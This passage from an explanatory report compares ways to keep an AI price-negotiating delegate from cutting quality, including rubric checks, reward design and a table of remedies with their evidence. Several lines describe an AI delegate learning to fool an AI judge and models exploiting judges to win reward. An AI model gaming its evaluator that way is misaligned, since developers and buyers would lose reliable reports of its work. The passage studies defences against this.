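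The company can at least check the rubric for omissions before training begins. Wang and Huang call the structure of AI performance measures "uniquely transparent". An employee, by contrast, may have to guess what her supervisor values.

A developer can also keep the AI judge out of the training reward, as Tabacof and Joglekar did by calculating their reward directly from the contract terms. They worried that judging each message would build somebody's preferred strategy into the reward. The food company could still use an AI judge to flag suspicious contracts for a manager. The delegate would have less chance to learn to fool the judge, though the problem could return if the developer repeatedly chose whichever version of the delegate the judge flagged least.

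### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Assumption it relies on | Does it carry over to an AI delegate? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muting the price incentive | The agent does careful work without pressure | Partly; reducing the size of the reward may change nothing | Moderate, from training on other tasks |
| Scoring quality along with price | The buyer can value quality and check it | Fully | Strong in some human procurement, weak for AI |
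| Dividing the work | The price agent can't affect quality | Partly | Weak |
| Limits on actions | Someone can enforce the limits | Fully for terms that software controls, partly for tactics | Weak, mostly proposals |
| Delayed rewards | Someone can observe the outcome and trace it to the deal | Partly; the model needs no patience, but training needs many outcomes | Moderate for shopping advice, untested under price pressure |
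| Ownership stake | The agent values money and bears losses | Not at all for the AI, though its developer can hold a stake | Moderate that promised pay has little effect, none on developers' fees |
| Human judgment | The judge recognizes good work and is hard to fool | Partly; people can check samples but are too slow for most training | Weak for AI negotiation |
| AI judges | The judge is accurate and the rubric is complete | Partly | Strong that models can exploit judges on other tasks, weak for negotiation |
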